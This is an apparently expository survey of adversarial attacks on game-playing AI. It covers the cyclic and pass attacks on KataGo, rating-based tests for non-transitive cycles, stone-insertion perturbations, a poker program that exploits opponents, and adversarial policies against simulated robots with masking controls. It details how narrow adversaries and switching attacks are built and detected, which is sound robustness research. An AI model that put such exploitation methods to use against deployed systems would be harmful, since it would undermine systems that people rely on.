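Rock-paper-scissors is cyclic in this sense. Most games have both a transitive and a cyclic part, which can be separated by using each player's average score against the population as its rating $f$. The differences between ratings form the transitive part, and the rest of each pairwise score is the cyclic part. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), a paper on training language models from preferences, proves that no other split is possible for a given population. Averaging over all opponents removes the cyclic part, so the ratings must equal the average scores, up to a constant that cancels in every difference.

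In a population of only these three players, the values in the table give ratings of +192 for KataGo, +80 for the adversary and −273 for the novice. These ratings predict that KataGo leads the adversary by 112 points, but it actually trails by 623. The difference of 735 is the cyclic part, which has the same size in the other two pairings.

The split depends heavily on who is in the population. With only three players, the adversary looks nearly as good as KataGo, because one of its two opponents is KataGo. If a thousand club players joined, the adversary's average would fall far below KataGo's. The sum $C$ for the original three players would stay the same, because ratings cancel around a triangle whatever their values.

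Balduzzi and colleagues also explain why self-play can leave such a cycle in place. A program that learns to beat its own latest version improves in general only if beating that version also means beating all the earlier ones, and more broadly only if the game is transitive. They write that cycles often arise in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, such as poker and the video game StarCraft. Go has neither, so relying on self-play seemed relatively safe.

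A single rating per player can't represent a cycle. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) therefore proposes a multidimensional Elo rating, which gives each player several numbers so that the system can also predict cyclic results.

### Do cycles shrink as players improve?

There was a second reason to expect little non-transitivity from a program as strong as KataGo. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that in the games people play, non-transitivity increases quickly from the lowest skill levels and then decreases towards the highest. Plotted with skill as height and non-transitivity as width, the strategies form the shape of a spinning top. In the wide part, two players of equal skill can have very lopsided results because one style counters the other. Near the top this variety disappears, and results depend mostly on skill.

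If so, self-play might run into cycles early in training, but results involving a superhuman program should be mostly transitive. Wang and colleagues point out this implication and report that their adversaries' results contradict it.

Whether they contradict Czarnecki and colleagues' own claim depends on how close KataGo is to perfect play. Every player in a cycle loses to another player in it, but nobody has a winning record against a perfect player when the colours alternate. A perfect player therefore can't belong to a cycle, so cycles must disappear at the very top of Go. KataGo may be much further from the top than its results against humans suggest. If so, the spinning top could still describe the game, but nobody could use it to argue that a superhuman program is free of large cycles, because a superhuman program isn't necessarily near the top.

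The evidence for the spinning-top shape may also come from the wrong players. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) shows how researchers look for the shape in game records. The method sorts players into bands by Elo rating and tabulates the results between bands. It then finds the mixture of bands that no other band can beat, groups those bands into a cluster, and repeats the process with the rest. A cluster's average rating gives its height on the spinning top, and its number of bands gives the width.

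Such a method can detect cycles only among players in the records. A similar survey of Go in 2021 would have included KataGo and many thousands of people, but no cyclic adversary, because nobody had trained one yet. So cycles may shrink with skill among players who are all trying to play well, but that pattern may not hold once someone searches specifically for a strategy that beats one program. The second case matters for robustness because attackers do that kind of search.

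### Cycles that are not attacks

If differences in style alone produce cycles, a cycle isn't enough to prove an attack. Three equally strong players might each beat the next in 55% of games without any of them being an adversary. The Elo gaps around that cycle would sum to 105 points, or to 211 if each player won 60%.

Luck can also produce cycles. If three players are equally matched and each pair plays an odd number of games, there are eight equally likely patterns of who wins each pairing. Two of them are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time. The adversary's 97.3% win rate over a thousand games rules out luck as the explanation for its wins over KataGo, and the server games nearly rule it out for its losses to amateurs.

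Wang and colleagues don't say how large a cycle must be. *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games* (2020) describes a toy game in which some strategies are strictly better than others, but players also get a bonus for winning at rock-paper-scissors, and a coin flip sometimes decides the game. As the bonus grows, skill explains less of the variation in results. If we leave out the coin flip and make the bonus worth two levels of skill, a player can beat someone one level higher by choosing the right counter, but never someone ten levels higher. This suggests judging a cycle by the gap in ordinary skill that it spans. The cyclic adversary ranks with novices but beats a program stronger than any human, which is a much larger gap than a clash of styles normally covers.

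The team estimated the strength of the same AlphaZero replica from its results against different programs with known ranks. Its results against GnuGo gave a rating of 3,174, while those against Pachi gave 3,419 or 3,813, depending on how much Pachi searched. So ratings can disagree by about 640 points with no attack involved, partly because of errors in the ranks and conversions. I would read little into a sum of a few hundred points from a chain of this kind, but a sum of 1,500 or 2,200 is hard to explain as an ordinary discrepancy.

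The size of the sum doesn't determine which player is the adversary, however, because a cycle has no starting point. KataGo beats ELF OpenGo in ordinary matches, ELF OpenGo won 96.5% of its games against the cyclic adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. In that order, KataGo is the adversary, ELF OpenGo is the victim and the cyclic adversary is the baseline opponent. Even if KataGo won only 60% of its games against ELF OpenGo (an assumed figure), the sum would be about 1,270 points. KataGo's victory over ELF OpenGo would then meet the definition of an attack, although a definition should exclude this case.

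The definition is too easy to satisfy because it accepts any baseline opponent. If a new program beats an old one by playing better Go, someone could still train a narrow adversary that beats the new program. If the old program happened to beat that adversary, the three would form a cycle, and the new program would then qualify as an attacker even though its play had not changed.

The remedy is to require an ordinary baseline opponent, one whose results against many other players fit a single rating reasonably well. The novice and the people on the server qualify, but the cyclic adversary does not. Results from many players also show which pairing doesn't fit the ratings. KataGo's win rate against ELF OpenGo is about what their other results predict, while the adversary's win rate against KataGo is very different from what its other results predict. For this reason, the 2,300 server games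 are stronger evidence than the novice's wins, although both complete a cycle.

### Attacks without a cycle

A program could switch between the cyclic adversary and a copy of KataGo, using the cyclic attack against KataGo and playing strong, conventional Go against everyone else. It would win the same games against KataGo as the cyclic adversary does, but it would also beat every amateur. No ordinary player would lose to KataGo and beat this program, so there would be no non-transitive cycle.

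The switching rule is plausible. With gray-box access, the attacker can check whether the opponent's moves are the ones KataGo would choose. If KataGo plays its network's top-ranked move 80% of the time and other strong players choose the same move 50% of the time, each match multiplies the odds that the opponent is KataGo by 1.6, and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.4. After 20 moves by the opponent, 16 of them matches, the odds have risen by a factor of about 47. The program can wait this long because an attacker can begin the encirclement later with stones that already look dead.

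The graded measure still detects this attack, given a suitable baseline opponent. In the next table, the baseline opponent doesn't share KataGo's flaw. It loses 60% of its games against KataGo but beats the cyclic adversary 99% of the time. All the win rates are assumed except the cyclic adversary's win rate against KataGo, and the leads are in Elo points.

| Player that beats KataGo | Its lead over KataGo | KataGo's lead over the baseline opponent | Baseline opponent's lead over this player | Sum | Cycle? |
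|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic adversary | +623 | +70 | +798 | 1,491 | Yes |
| Switching program | +623 | +70 | −70 | 623 | No |
| Generally stronger program | +623 | +70 | −693 | 0 | No |

The switching program is no stronger than KataGo against the baseline opponent, so its 97.3% win rate against KataGo is unexpected. A generally stronger program does better against both KataGo and the baseline opponent, and the sum is zero. The strict test treats the switching program and the generally stronger program alike.

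The measure fails if the baseline opponent has the same flaw as the victim and the switching program attacks it too. If the program also won 97.3% of its games against the baseline, the sum would drop to 70, and the attack would look like superior skill. This is a practical problem in Go because several other leading programs share KataGo's trouble with rings. The baseline opponent would have to be a person or a program with a defence against the attack.

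An expert who learns the attack from the adversary's games is a real version of the switching program. Kellin Pelrine used it to win 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts his ordinary strength at about 6 dan amateur, roughly comparable to an international master in chess. Professionals would presumably beat him and lose to the bot, so he is still part of a cycle. But if the world's best player learned the same attack, there would be no stronger human to complete a cycle, even though the moves against the bot could be identical.

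### AlphaExploitem: exploiting weak players without becoming weak

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) deliberately tried to avoid the cycle in poker. They built a program that uses an opponent's past hands to adjust to its mistakes. It extends an earlier program, AlphaHoldem, which uses only the current hand. One part of the new network summarises each completed hand against the same opponent, another combines the summaries, and the result helps determine the next action.

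The program trained against strong earlier versions of itself, a wider range of its past versions, and a set of deliberately bad players, such as a "maniac" that raises 95% of the time in Leduc poker and a "calling station" that always calls. In Leduc, it won about 1.0 big blinds a hand against these bad players, compared with 0.5 for a version of AlphaHoldem that trained only against strong versions of itself. In Kuhn poker, the figures were 0.38 and 0.03. The advantage in Leduc remained against twelve bad players that the program had never faced in training.

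Murgoci and colleagues hid the record of earlier hands from the trained program to measure how much of its profit came from studying the opponent. In Leduc poker, its winnings fell from 1.10 to 0.54 big blinds a hand against the familiar opponents and from 1.16 to 0.52 against the new ones. About half its profit therefore depended on knowledge of the particular opponent.

AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even against a Nash equilibrium policy in Leduc poker. No tested player both lost to the maniac and beat AlphaExploitem by a meaningful amount, so these results contain no cycle. Yet much of AlphaExploitem's profit comes from exploiting specific flaws. If an attack must produce a cycle, a program that exploits such flaws can avoid being counted as an attack by playing the rest of the game well.

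This evidence is incomplete, because breaking even against an equilibrium doesn't show that a player is hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper breaks even against the equilibrium. Poker equilibria profit from some mistakes, including many that the deliberately bad players make, but not necessarily from all of them. An opponent might raise like a maniac for fifty hands, wait for AlphaExploitem to adjust, and then exploit the adjustment. If that opponent also lost to a real maniac, there would be a cycle after all. Nearly all the test opponents followed fixed policies, and Murgoci and colleagues say they haven't properly evaluated opponents that change their play. As with exploitability, finding no cycle among the tested opponents doesn't rule out a cycle involving others.

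### Does non-transitivity belong to the strategy or the player?

The switching program and the expert can both play in more than one way. Their results against other opponents depend on which way they choose, so those results are weak evidence about the attack. The test works better when applied to a strategy that the player has to keep using. If the switching program is made to identify a novice as KataGo, it will build its trap against someone who may well capture the stones inside the ring. If the novice wins, the results form a cycle again, because the trap strategy beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the trap strategy.

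The games on KGS were close to this experiment, because the adversary searched as though every person it met were KataGo. Its rank of 17 kyu is therefore a fairly good measure of how its strategy against KataGo fares against anyone else, but a doubtful measure of how well it could play against people.

Holding the strategy fixed is harder in AlphaExploitem, because a single network produces the whole range of play and shifts gradually as evidence comes in. A tester could give it the record of a maniac's hands while it plays against a solid player. If it then lost heavily, its strategy for beating maniacs would be non-transitive, even though the program as a whole had shown no cycle.

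## Fair conditions: the rules, the victim's strength and the attacker's powers

Wang and colleagues published the pass attack in late 2022, before the cyclic attack, and several Go players objected that it was unfair. KataGo appears to be far ahead at the end of the games it loses this way, and it plays them with little or no search. The wins might therefore come from the scoring rules or from a weakened victim, and if so, they would be weak evidence about how KataGo ordinarily plays.

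### How the pass attack wins

The adversary takes one corner of the board and lets KataGo surround most of the rest. It also scatters stones through KataGo's area, where they have almost no chance of surviving. KataGo estimates that it is winning easily, and it passes. The adversary then passes too, ending the game, and wins on the count.

The count follows the Tromp-Taylor rules, a short rule set for computer Go. Each player scores a point for every stone they have on the board and for every empty point that connects, through other empty points, only to stones of their own colour. If an empty area touches both colours, neither player scores for it. The rules have no step for removing dead stones, so a player who wants them off the board must capture them before passing.

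When two people finish a game, they agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. If they can't agree, they play on or ask a referee. The made-up position below shows how much removing dead stones can matter. The adversary is Black, KataGo is White, and neither side has captured anything.

| Part of the board | Points | Human scoring | Tromp-Taylor scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black's corner, with 31 stones and 79 empty points | 110 | Black | Black |
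| Black's scattered stones | 25 | White | Black |
| White's stones | 55 | White | White |
| Empty points that connect to both colours | 171 | White | Neither |
| White's compensation for moving second | 6.5 | White | White |
| Result | | White wins by 147.5 | Black wins by 73.5 |

The real games look much like this. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo without search passed and lost in 247, and won the three in which it didn't pass. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a neural network can evaluate these positions.

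### Did the attack win on a technicality?

Critics made this charge in a thread on the forum LessWrong that has the same title as the first version of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. They pointed out that KataGo would win the sample games under any scoring that people use. One commenter said they could just as well invent a rule that five stones in a row wins and beat KataGo, because KataGo wouldn't try to stop them.

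KataGo had trained under the rules used in the contest. Its training varied the rules from game to game, and the network receives the current rules as part of its input. Wu told the team privately that the exact version used in the experiments made up a few percent of the training data. The share rises to between 10% and 20% if we include versions that differ only in ways that don't matter here. No other rule set was more common.

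Wang and colleagues switched off KataGo's features for playing in a more human way. One of these, friendlyPassOk, makes KataGo pass sooner when a game seems nearly over, as human opponents generally prefer. Some people suspected that this option explained the early passes, but it could not have done so while switched off.

A more technical version of the charge concerned a difference between the original Tromp-Taylor rules and the rules KataGo trained under. A group is "pass-alive" if the opponent could never capture it, even if its owner passed on every turn. KataGo's training rules automatically remove enemy stones from territory that pass-alive groups enclose. One critic on LessWrong concluded that KataGo had trained under a rule that would have made it the winner of these games, and the team had then tested it without that rule.

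The team had used the modified rules in its tests, but they made no difference in the sample games because KataGo's surrounding stones were not pass-alive. The adversary could still have captured them if given a huge number of unanswered moves, so the scattered stones stayed on the board. The critic checked the definition and withdrew the claim, adding that the researchers were "definitely onto something".

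With a modest amount of search, KataGo plays on instead of passing, because the search shows that it would lose if both sides passed. This is the best evidence that its early pass was a mistake. If KataGo had been playing for a win under human scoring, looking further ahead would only have confirmed that passing was safe. The early pass is therefore an error under the rules that KataGo itself uses.

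Another commenter accepted all this but still doubted that it was a problem for KataGo, because the network suggests moves and the search is meant to correct its mistakes. A member of the research team had replied that the network learns to imitate the search, so training had taught it to avoid this error too. The commenter answered that training can teach this only if such positions come up, and they may be very rare in self-play. Teaching the network about them might also use up capacity it needs for ordinary positions, or make KataGo slower to pass against people.

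This seems right as a judgement of how much the flaw matters to KataGo's users, but it is no longer an objection about rules. Anyone who argues this way accepts that the network fails at the game it trained for, and claims that nobody should run it alone.

The cyclic attack avoids the scoring dispute because the adversary actually captures the ring, which counts under human scoring as well.

### The pass-alive defence and its new flaw

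Wang and colleagues patched KataGo to stop the pass attack. After each search, the patch removes passing from the list of moves unless KataGo has no legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. It also prevents KataGo from playing inside that territory, because a program that could not pass might otherwise fill in its own liberties until it lost the whole area.

The patch stopped the attack in every test game, but it made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play. The patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits each, a deficit of about 30 Elo points. It also keeps playing long after the result is clear, which Wang and colleagues admit frustrates human opponents.

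The patch also created a flaw in positions called seki. In a seki, a black group and a white group share their last liberties, and neither side can safely attack. In a simple case, the groups share two empty points. If Black plays on one, White plays on the other and captures Black's group, and the same is true with the colours reversed. Both players should leave the area alone and pass when nothing else on the board is worth playing.

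Wang and colleagues give an example of such a position, in which the original KataGo passes correctly with 128 visits. The patched version is not allowed to pass, because the two shared points are legal moves outside its pass-alive territory. It can play harmless moves elsewhere, but once those run out, it has to play into the seki and lose its stones.

If an adversary learned to create these positions and won only by waiting for the forced mistake, that would be a genuine attack on the patched program, and a developer who released the patch would have to take it seriously. But the flaw would come from a few lines of code that the researchers added, so we would learn nothing from it about KataGo as Wu released it, or about self-play training.

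This matters for the cyclic attack because the adversary trained against patched victims and could have learned to exploit the patch. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested it against the original program. With 4,096 visits, the patched KataGo lost 95.7% of 1,052 games, while the original lost 97.3%. An attack that depended on the patch would have done much worse against the original, so the cyclic adversary exploits a flaw that existed before the patch.

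### How strong is KataGo without search?

The pass attack works mainly against KataGo without search, but people normally use KataGo with search. In xutw21's Reddit thread on *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a critic described this as "breaking a component in isolation" and then drawing conclusions about a very different system. How serious this objection is depends on how well KataGo plays without search.

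Wang and colleagues estimate its rating at about 2,738 on the scale of goratings.org, a website that rates professional players. This is the level of a weak professional. Nobody had tested this network in serious matches against professionals, so the team worked down from the top human through a chain of programs:

| Player | Basis for the step | Change in Elo | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top human player | goratings.org | | 3,845 |
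| ELF OpenGo, early network, 80,000 visits | Assumed to beat the top human at least 90% of the time | +400 | 4,245 |
| ELF OpenGo, final network, 80,000 visits | Comparison of the two ELF networks | +150 | 4,395 |
| KataGo's best network of 2019, 80,000 visits | Slightly stronger than ELF's final network at 1,600 visits each | 0 | 4,395 |
| The same KataGo network, 1,600 visits | Extrapolation from games between KataGo networks | −834 | 3,561 |
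| KataGo's best network of 2022, no search | Won 27 of 3,200 games against the player above | −823 | 2,738 |

Two other comparisons give similar results. Bots running a slightly older network without search ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th on the Go server KGS, close to people who ranked between 6th and 78th in Europe. Some people on such servers secretly use programs, which would make these bots look weaker than they are. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, an earlier self-play program, was rated 3,055 without search, close to the version of AlphaGo that beat the professional Fan Hui, though the scale may differ slightly from that of goratings.org.

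More search raises KataGo's rating. The team estimates that the 2022 network is rated 3,063 with 8 visits, which would put it among the top 500 players in the world, and 4,500 with 512 visits. Ratings rise roughly with the logarithm of visits, so we can interpolate between these two estimates. Each doubling then adds about 240 points, and KataGo matches the top human at around 80 visits. This is consistent with the team's more cautious statement that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits.

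### Does the cycle undermine the estimate?

Wang and colleagues say that their estimate of KataGo's strength "critically assumes the transitivity of Elo at high levels of play". Their attack completes a cycle with Elo gaps that add up to roughly 2,200 points, so it may seem inconsistent to rely on a chain of Elo differences to show that KataGo is superhuman.

The large cycle, however, includes a program that trained only to beat KataGo. Everyone in the chain above was trying to play good Go, and results between such players usually fit a single rating much better. The fit is still imperfect, since the team's estimates for the AlphaZero replica span 640 points. If the rating for KataGo with 512 visits were too high by that much, its true rating would be 3,860, still slightly above the top human's.

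The assumed 400-point lead of ELF's early network over the best player could be too large. The network won all 20 of its games against four professionals, who ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world, but 20 wins show with 95% confidence only that its win rate against such players is above 83%. If the true lead were zero, every later rating would drop by 400 points, but KataGo with 512 visits would still be at 4,100.

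The rating differences between KataGo networks could be wrong in a different way, because a program may gain more from search against a near-copy of itself than against a human. If all these differences were really half as large as they look, the rating without search would rise from 2,738 to about 3,570, while the rating with 512 visits would barely change, from 4,500 to about 4,450. The chain goes down by 1,657 points to reach KataGo without search and then up by 1,762 to reach KataGo with 512 visits, so the errors in the rating with 512 visits nearly cancel.

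The estimate of weak professional strength is therefore quite uncertain, but the claim that KataGo is superhuman with 512 visits is fairly secure. Even if we halve the differences and also remove ELF's lead, KataGo's rating with 512 visits is still about 4,050.

### What the ten-million-visit result answers

The objection about strength is a serious one against the pass attack. In the abstract of its first version, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* claims a win rate above 80% when KataGo uses enough search to be "near-superhuman". According to a commenter on LessWrong, Wu could reproduce the bad passes without search, but they disappeared with even a tiny amount of it. Wu later confirmed that the weakness exists.

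Wang and colleagues repeated these tests with settings closer to normal match play and found that the attack fails once KataGo has 32 visits. By the interpolation above, KataGo's rating at 32 visits is about 3,540, well below the top human's. The pass attack therefore shows a flaw in a strong network, but it doesn't show that anyone can beat a superhuman program this way.

The cyclic attack is much less open to this objection. The adversary won 72% of 50 games against KataGo when KataGo used ten million visits per move. That is more than 100,000 times the search KataGo seems to need to match the top human and 125 times what ELF used in its games against professionals. A single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. Even if the ratings were off by a few hundred points, this victim would still be a strong player. The researchers also didn't remove a safeguard that ordinary users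 would have, since ordinary users run far less search.

Fifty games is a small sample, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 83%, so the winning record is unlikely to be due to chance. The search ran on 1,024 threads, which can make each visit less useful because new visits start before the results of others are available. This might reduce playing strength somewhat, but hardly enough to offset such a large search. The adversary also won 82% of 50 games against KataGo when KataGo used one million visits on only ten threads.

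Nobody has measured the strength of this slow version against people, so its superhuman rating still depends on the chain from ELF and on the assumption that extra search helps. Wang and colleagues replaced "professional-level" with "superhuman" in the title of the peer-reviewed version of the paper, published in 2023. The cyclic results justify that change, but the pass attack alone would not.

### Adding stones to the position

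In both of these attacks, the adversary can only make legal moves on its own turns. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, let their attacker change the position directly. They took positions from recorded games and added one stone, or one black and one white stone, without changing who was winning. They then checked whether the program made a losing move it would not have made in the original position.

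This is close to the original use of "adversarial" in image recognition, but in Go it is harder to say which changes are irrelevant, because everyone can see an extra stone. Lan and colleagues used the strongest available KataGo network with 800 simulations (in effect, visits) as an examiner. Let $V(s)$ be the examiner's estimate of the win probability for the player to move in position $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ its estimate if that player makes move $a$. The altered position is $s'$, and the program under test plays $a$ in the original and $a'$ in the altered one. With their looser threshold for a bad move, the main conditions are

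$$|V(s)-V(s')|\le 0.1,\qquad |Q(s,a)-V(s)|\le 0.15,\qquad |Q(s',a')-V(s')|\ge 0.5.$$

These conditions mean that the extra stones barely change the win probability, that the program plays well in the original position $s$, and that its move $a'$ in the altered position $s'$ loses at least half the win probability. The original move $a$ must also still be good in $s'$, and $a'$ must be bad in $s$, so a person who sees both moves can check the mistake. Each added stone must be worth no more than a pass and lie inside one side's territory.

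The same stones could also fool the examiner, particularly when the program under test was also KataGo. Lan and colleagues therefore made the examiner consider the best move from the original position before giving its estimate for the altered one.

A typical game had about 600,000 altered positions, too many for the examiner to check. The method works backwards from the end of the game and first uses the program under test, which is much faster than the examiner, to rule out over 99% of the positions. This usually makes the search more than a hundred times faster.

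Lan and colleagues tested four programs on 99 games by professionals and strong programs. When the programs played without search, two added stones were enough to make KataGo choose a losing move in 92% of games, and each of the other three in 96% or 97%. They also tested KataGo with 50 simulations on 19 AlphaGo Zero games. One added stone was enough in 4 games, and up to two were enough in 13. In one of these, KataGo could have killed a large white group by playing at the edge of the board. With the two stones added, it saved four of its own stones instead and gave up far more territory.

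An attack on a game succeeds if at least one altered position, out of hundreds of thousands, produces a losing move. Success against KataGo in 13 of 19 games (68%) therefore shows that a search can find such mistakes in most of the games tested, but not how common they are among altered positions.

Three amateur Go players, ranked 2 kyu, 3 dan and 5 dan, reviewed 100 randomly chosen examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of the examples, and accepted the rest after longer discussion. They could recognise every losing move as a mistake when the program played without search, but only 70% when it used search, because search tends to remove the most obvious errors.

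### Is it fair to change the position?

Wang and colleagues object that the added stones become part of the recent move history, which KataGo's network receives along with the board. One of the added turns belongs to KataGo itself, so the input indicates that KataGo has just chosen a pointless move (or a pass, if the attacker adds only one stone), which would almost never happen in self-play. They also argue that anyone who could force KataGo's move would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign or play the worst move on the board.

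Lan and colleagues' results partly support the first criticism. They noticed that their attack often works because the programs rely too much on the last move. In the example above, KataGo's network finds the right move even without search if the history ends with a particular white move near the threatened group. When they averaged the network's output over two move histories for the same position, the attack's success rate without search fell from 84% to 58% with one added stone and from 100% to 89% with two. The strange history therefore explains some of the failures, but most remain after averaging.

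The second criticism assumes that the attacker is trying to win a game. An attacker with complete control of KataGo's moves could win more easily, but Lan and colleagues don't allow that control. A stone that seriously harmed KataGo's position would fail their first condition. They want to test whether a program can play sensibly from any legal position, as a competent person can.

This ability also matters in practice, because many people use KataGo to review amateur games. Pointless moves are common in those games, though they may be nearly impossible in KataGo's self-play. Lan and colleagues' method worked about as well on amateur games from a popular Go server as on most of their other collections.

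Wang and colleagues accept that unusual positions can be useful evidence. They built one by hand in which Black's stones form several disconnected columns beside a large white group. Whenever White plays between two columns, Black only has to connect them. If White plays elsewhere, Black can connect any pair. By playing this way, Black eventually surrounds the white group and wins. When KataGo plays against itself from this position, it loses 40% of games as Black, perhaps because missing one reply at any point in the long sequence loses the game. An earlier position of this kind, by their colleague Michael Dennis, inspired the project.

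So an altered position can reveal an error without showing that an opponent could exploit it. To exploit it, the opponent must be able to reach a bad position through legal moves while KataGo chooses its replies freely. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not steer a program into the positions they found, and they call this an open problem. They say the pass attack doesn't solve it, because KataGo would win those games under realistic scoring. They were responding to the first version of the Go paper, which contained only the pass attack. The cyclic adversary leads KataGo into losing positions by legal play and wins by capturing stones, which would count under any scoring.

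## Controls that show why the adversary wins

An adversary can beat a full-strength victim with legal moves for several reasons. KataGo might lose because it misjudges rings of stones, because it plays badly against anything strange, or because any opponent with that much search would beat it. Researchers tell these explanations apart with controls, changing one thing about the contest and keeping the rest the same. If a much simpler opponent wins just as often, the adversary's training added little. A small change to the victim that stops the losses suggests what caused them.

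The first systematic work of this kind, *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), used simulated robots. It changed both the opponent and the victim, and its experiments are still the clearest example of how to trace a win to a flaw.

### The robot contests

The contests take place in a physics simulator. Another research group had built them and released players that it had trained by self-play. Each player controls a jointed body. It observes the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints. Three of the contests are between humanoid figures:

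- **You Shall Not Pass:** A runner tries to cross a finish line, and a blocker wins if the runner doesn't get there.
- **Kick and Defend:** In a penalty shootout, the kicker wins by getting the ball between the posts. Otherwise the goalkeeper wins, provided that it stays near the goal.
- **Sumo Humans:** Two wrestlers meet in a round arena, and a wrestler wins by staying up after the other has fallen.

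A fourth contest, Sumo Ants, has the same rules as Sumo Humans but four-legged bodies.

The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps against older versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained against one frozen victim for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a reward only at the end of a contest, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. The attacker had less access than in the Go experiments, because it could play the victim any number of times but could not run the victim's network on positions it chose.

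The adversaries win without learning to block or keep goal. According to AIhub's *physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020), the adversary in the first two contests "never stands up nor touches the victim". In You Shall Not Pass, it drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without any contact.

### Random, motionless and ordinary opponents

Gleave and colleagues compared the adversaries with three kinds of baseline opponent: one that moves at random, one that applies no force to its joints, and the ordinary opponents from the released set. The win rates against one victim in each contest are from the slides for a talk by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, also titled *Adversarial Policies*. The last column is from the paper and covers all the victims.

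| Contest | Ordinary trained opponent | Adversary | Random or motionless opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% | under 1% |
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% | up to 30–50% |
| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% | under 1% |

The result is clearest in You Shall Not Pass. A blocker without muscle power presumably collapses near its starting point, so the runner faces a body on the ground, much as it does against the adversary. The runner still reaches the line more than 99% of the time. The random blocker moves in ways the runner never met in training, and it hardly ever stops the runner either. An inability to cope with fallen or unusual opponents therefore doesn't adequately explain the adversary's 86% win rate.

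In Kick and Defend, the same baselines make the attack look weaker. A goalkeeper that does nothing useful can win up to half the contests, because the kicker often misses on its own. The adversary wins 93%, which is far more than that but only 13 percentage points more than an ordinary goalkeeper. Without these baselines, a reader would credit the adversary with many misses it did not cause.

The wrestling results are weaker still. A wrestler that falls over loses at once, so the adversary kneels in a stable position in the centre of the arena. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of contests while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of contests, less than the best ordinary opponent did. Kneeling might be a sound way to wrestle, and if so, some of these wins would come from skill.

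### Blinding the victim

Comparisons with baseline opponents show that something about the adversary matters, but not what it is. Gleave and colleagues suspected that the adversary's posture was confusing the victim's network, so they made a "masked" victim that could not see it. This was the same trained victim, but with the opponent's joint positions in its input replaced by fixed values from a typical starting position. The masked victim still sensed its own body, including any contact, and the opponent's body was still physically there. They then repeated the contests with the same opponents.

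| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

When masking hides the adversarial blocker from the runner, the runner's share of wins rises from 14% to 99%. The blocker can still get in the way, so if that were how it won, the runner would do no better without seeing it and would probably do worse.

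This conclusion depends on the ordinary blocker's results, which rule out the possibility that the mask improves the runner in general, perhaps by removing information that its network handles badly. Masking makes the runner lose far more often to the ordinary blocker, as one would expect when it can't see where the blocker is. So seeing its opponent usually helps this runner, but hurts it when the adversary controls what it sees.

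For a sound player, seeing more could not hurt. Hold the adversary fixed and let $w(\rho)$ be the share of contests that a runner with policy $\rho$ wins against it. A runner that can see is free to ignore what it sees, so the masked runner's policy $m$ is one of the policies open to it. Therefore

$$\max_{\rho}\,w(\rho)\ \geq\ w(m)=0.99.$$

The normal runner wins 14% of games against the adversary, though some runner with the same body and senses could beat the adversary easily. The normal runner's reaction to the adversary's position accounts for at least 85 percentage points of its loss rate.

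The test replaces an unusual input with a familiar one, so it does not identify what about the posture is harmful. Gleave and colleagues therefore recorded the victim's activations, the numbers that its network computes internally from each observation, over 20,000 time steps against each opponent. They then fitted a statistical model to the activations from one ordinary opponent. The activations that the adversary caused were the least probable under this model.

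This fits the idea that the adversary wins by giving the network unfamiliar inputs, but that can't be the whole explanation. The random opponent caused activations nearly as improbable as the adversary's, yet it almost never wins in You Shall Not Pass or Sumo Humans. In Sumo Humans, even other ordinary wrestlers caused activations as improbable as the random opponent's. The adversary must be finding particular unfamiliar inputs that lead to bad actions, which the model of activations doesn't distinguish from harmless ones.

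### How masking produces a cycle

The masked runner also supplies the missing player for a non-transitive cycle. The adversary and the ordinary blocker can't meet, because both of them block, so a cycle of three is impossible here. With four players, the talk slides give one:

1. The adversary beats the normal runner (86%).
2. The normal runner beats the ordinary blocker (about 53%).
3. The ordinary blocker beats the masked runner (78%).
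4. The masked runner beats the adversary (99%).

These convert to Elo leads of about 315, 21, 220 and 798 points, which add up to about 1,350. Any general advantage of running over blocking cancels out in the sum, because runners win two of the pairings and blockers win the other two. If a rating for each player and one fixed advantage for a role explained all the results, the sum would be zero.

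With 1,000 contests per pairing, the 53% win rate in the second step is compatible with an even match. If that match is even, there is no strict cycle, but the sum is still about 1,330 points because nearly all of it comes from the other three steps. The graded measure is clearly the better one to report here.

The masked runner is also a better baseline than an unrelated player in one respect. It is the victim with a handicap, and it does worse than the victim against an ordinary blocker, so it would be very hard to argue that it beats the adversary through greater skill.

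### When the adversary wins by contact

Masking tests only for attacks that work through observation. Gleave and colleagues found a different kind of attack when they tried to defend the runner. Training it further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 11%. (A runner retrained against only the adversary no longer handled the ordinary blocker well. One retrained against both did better, though the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.) They then trained a new adversary against a retrained runner. The new adversary won 88% of the time against that runner and 76% against the original, by lying on the ground and tripping its victim.

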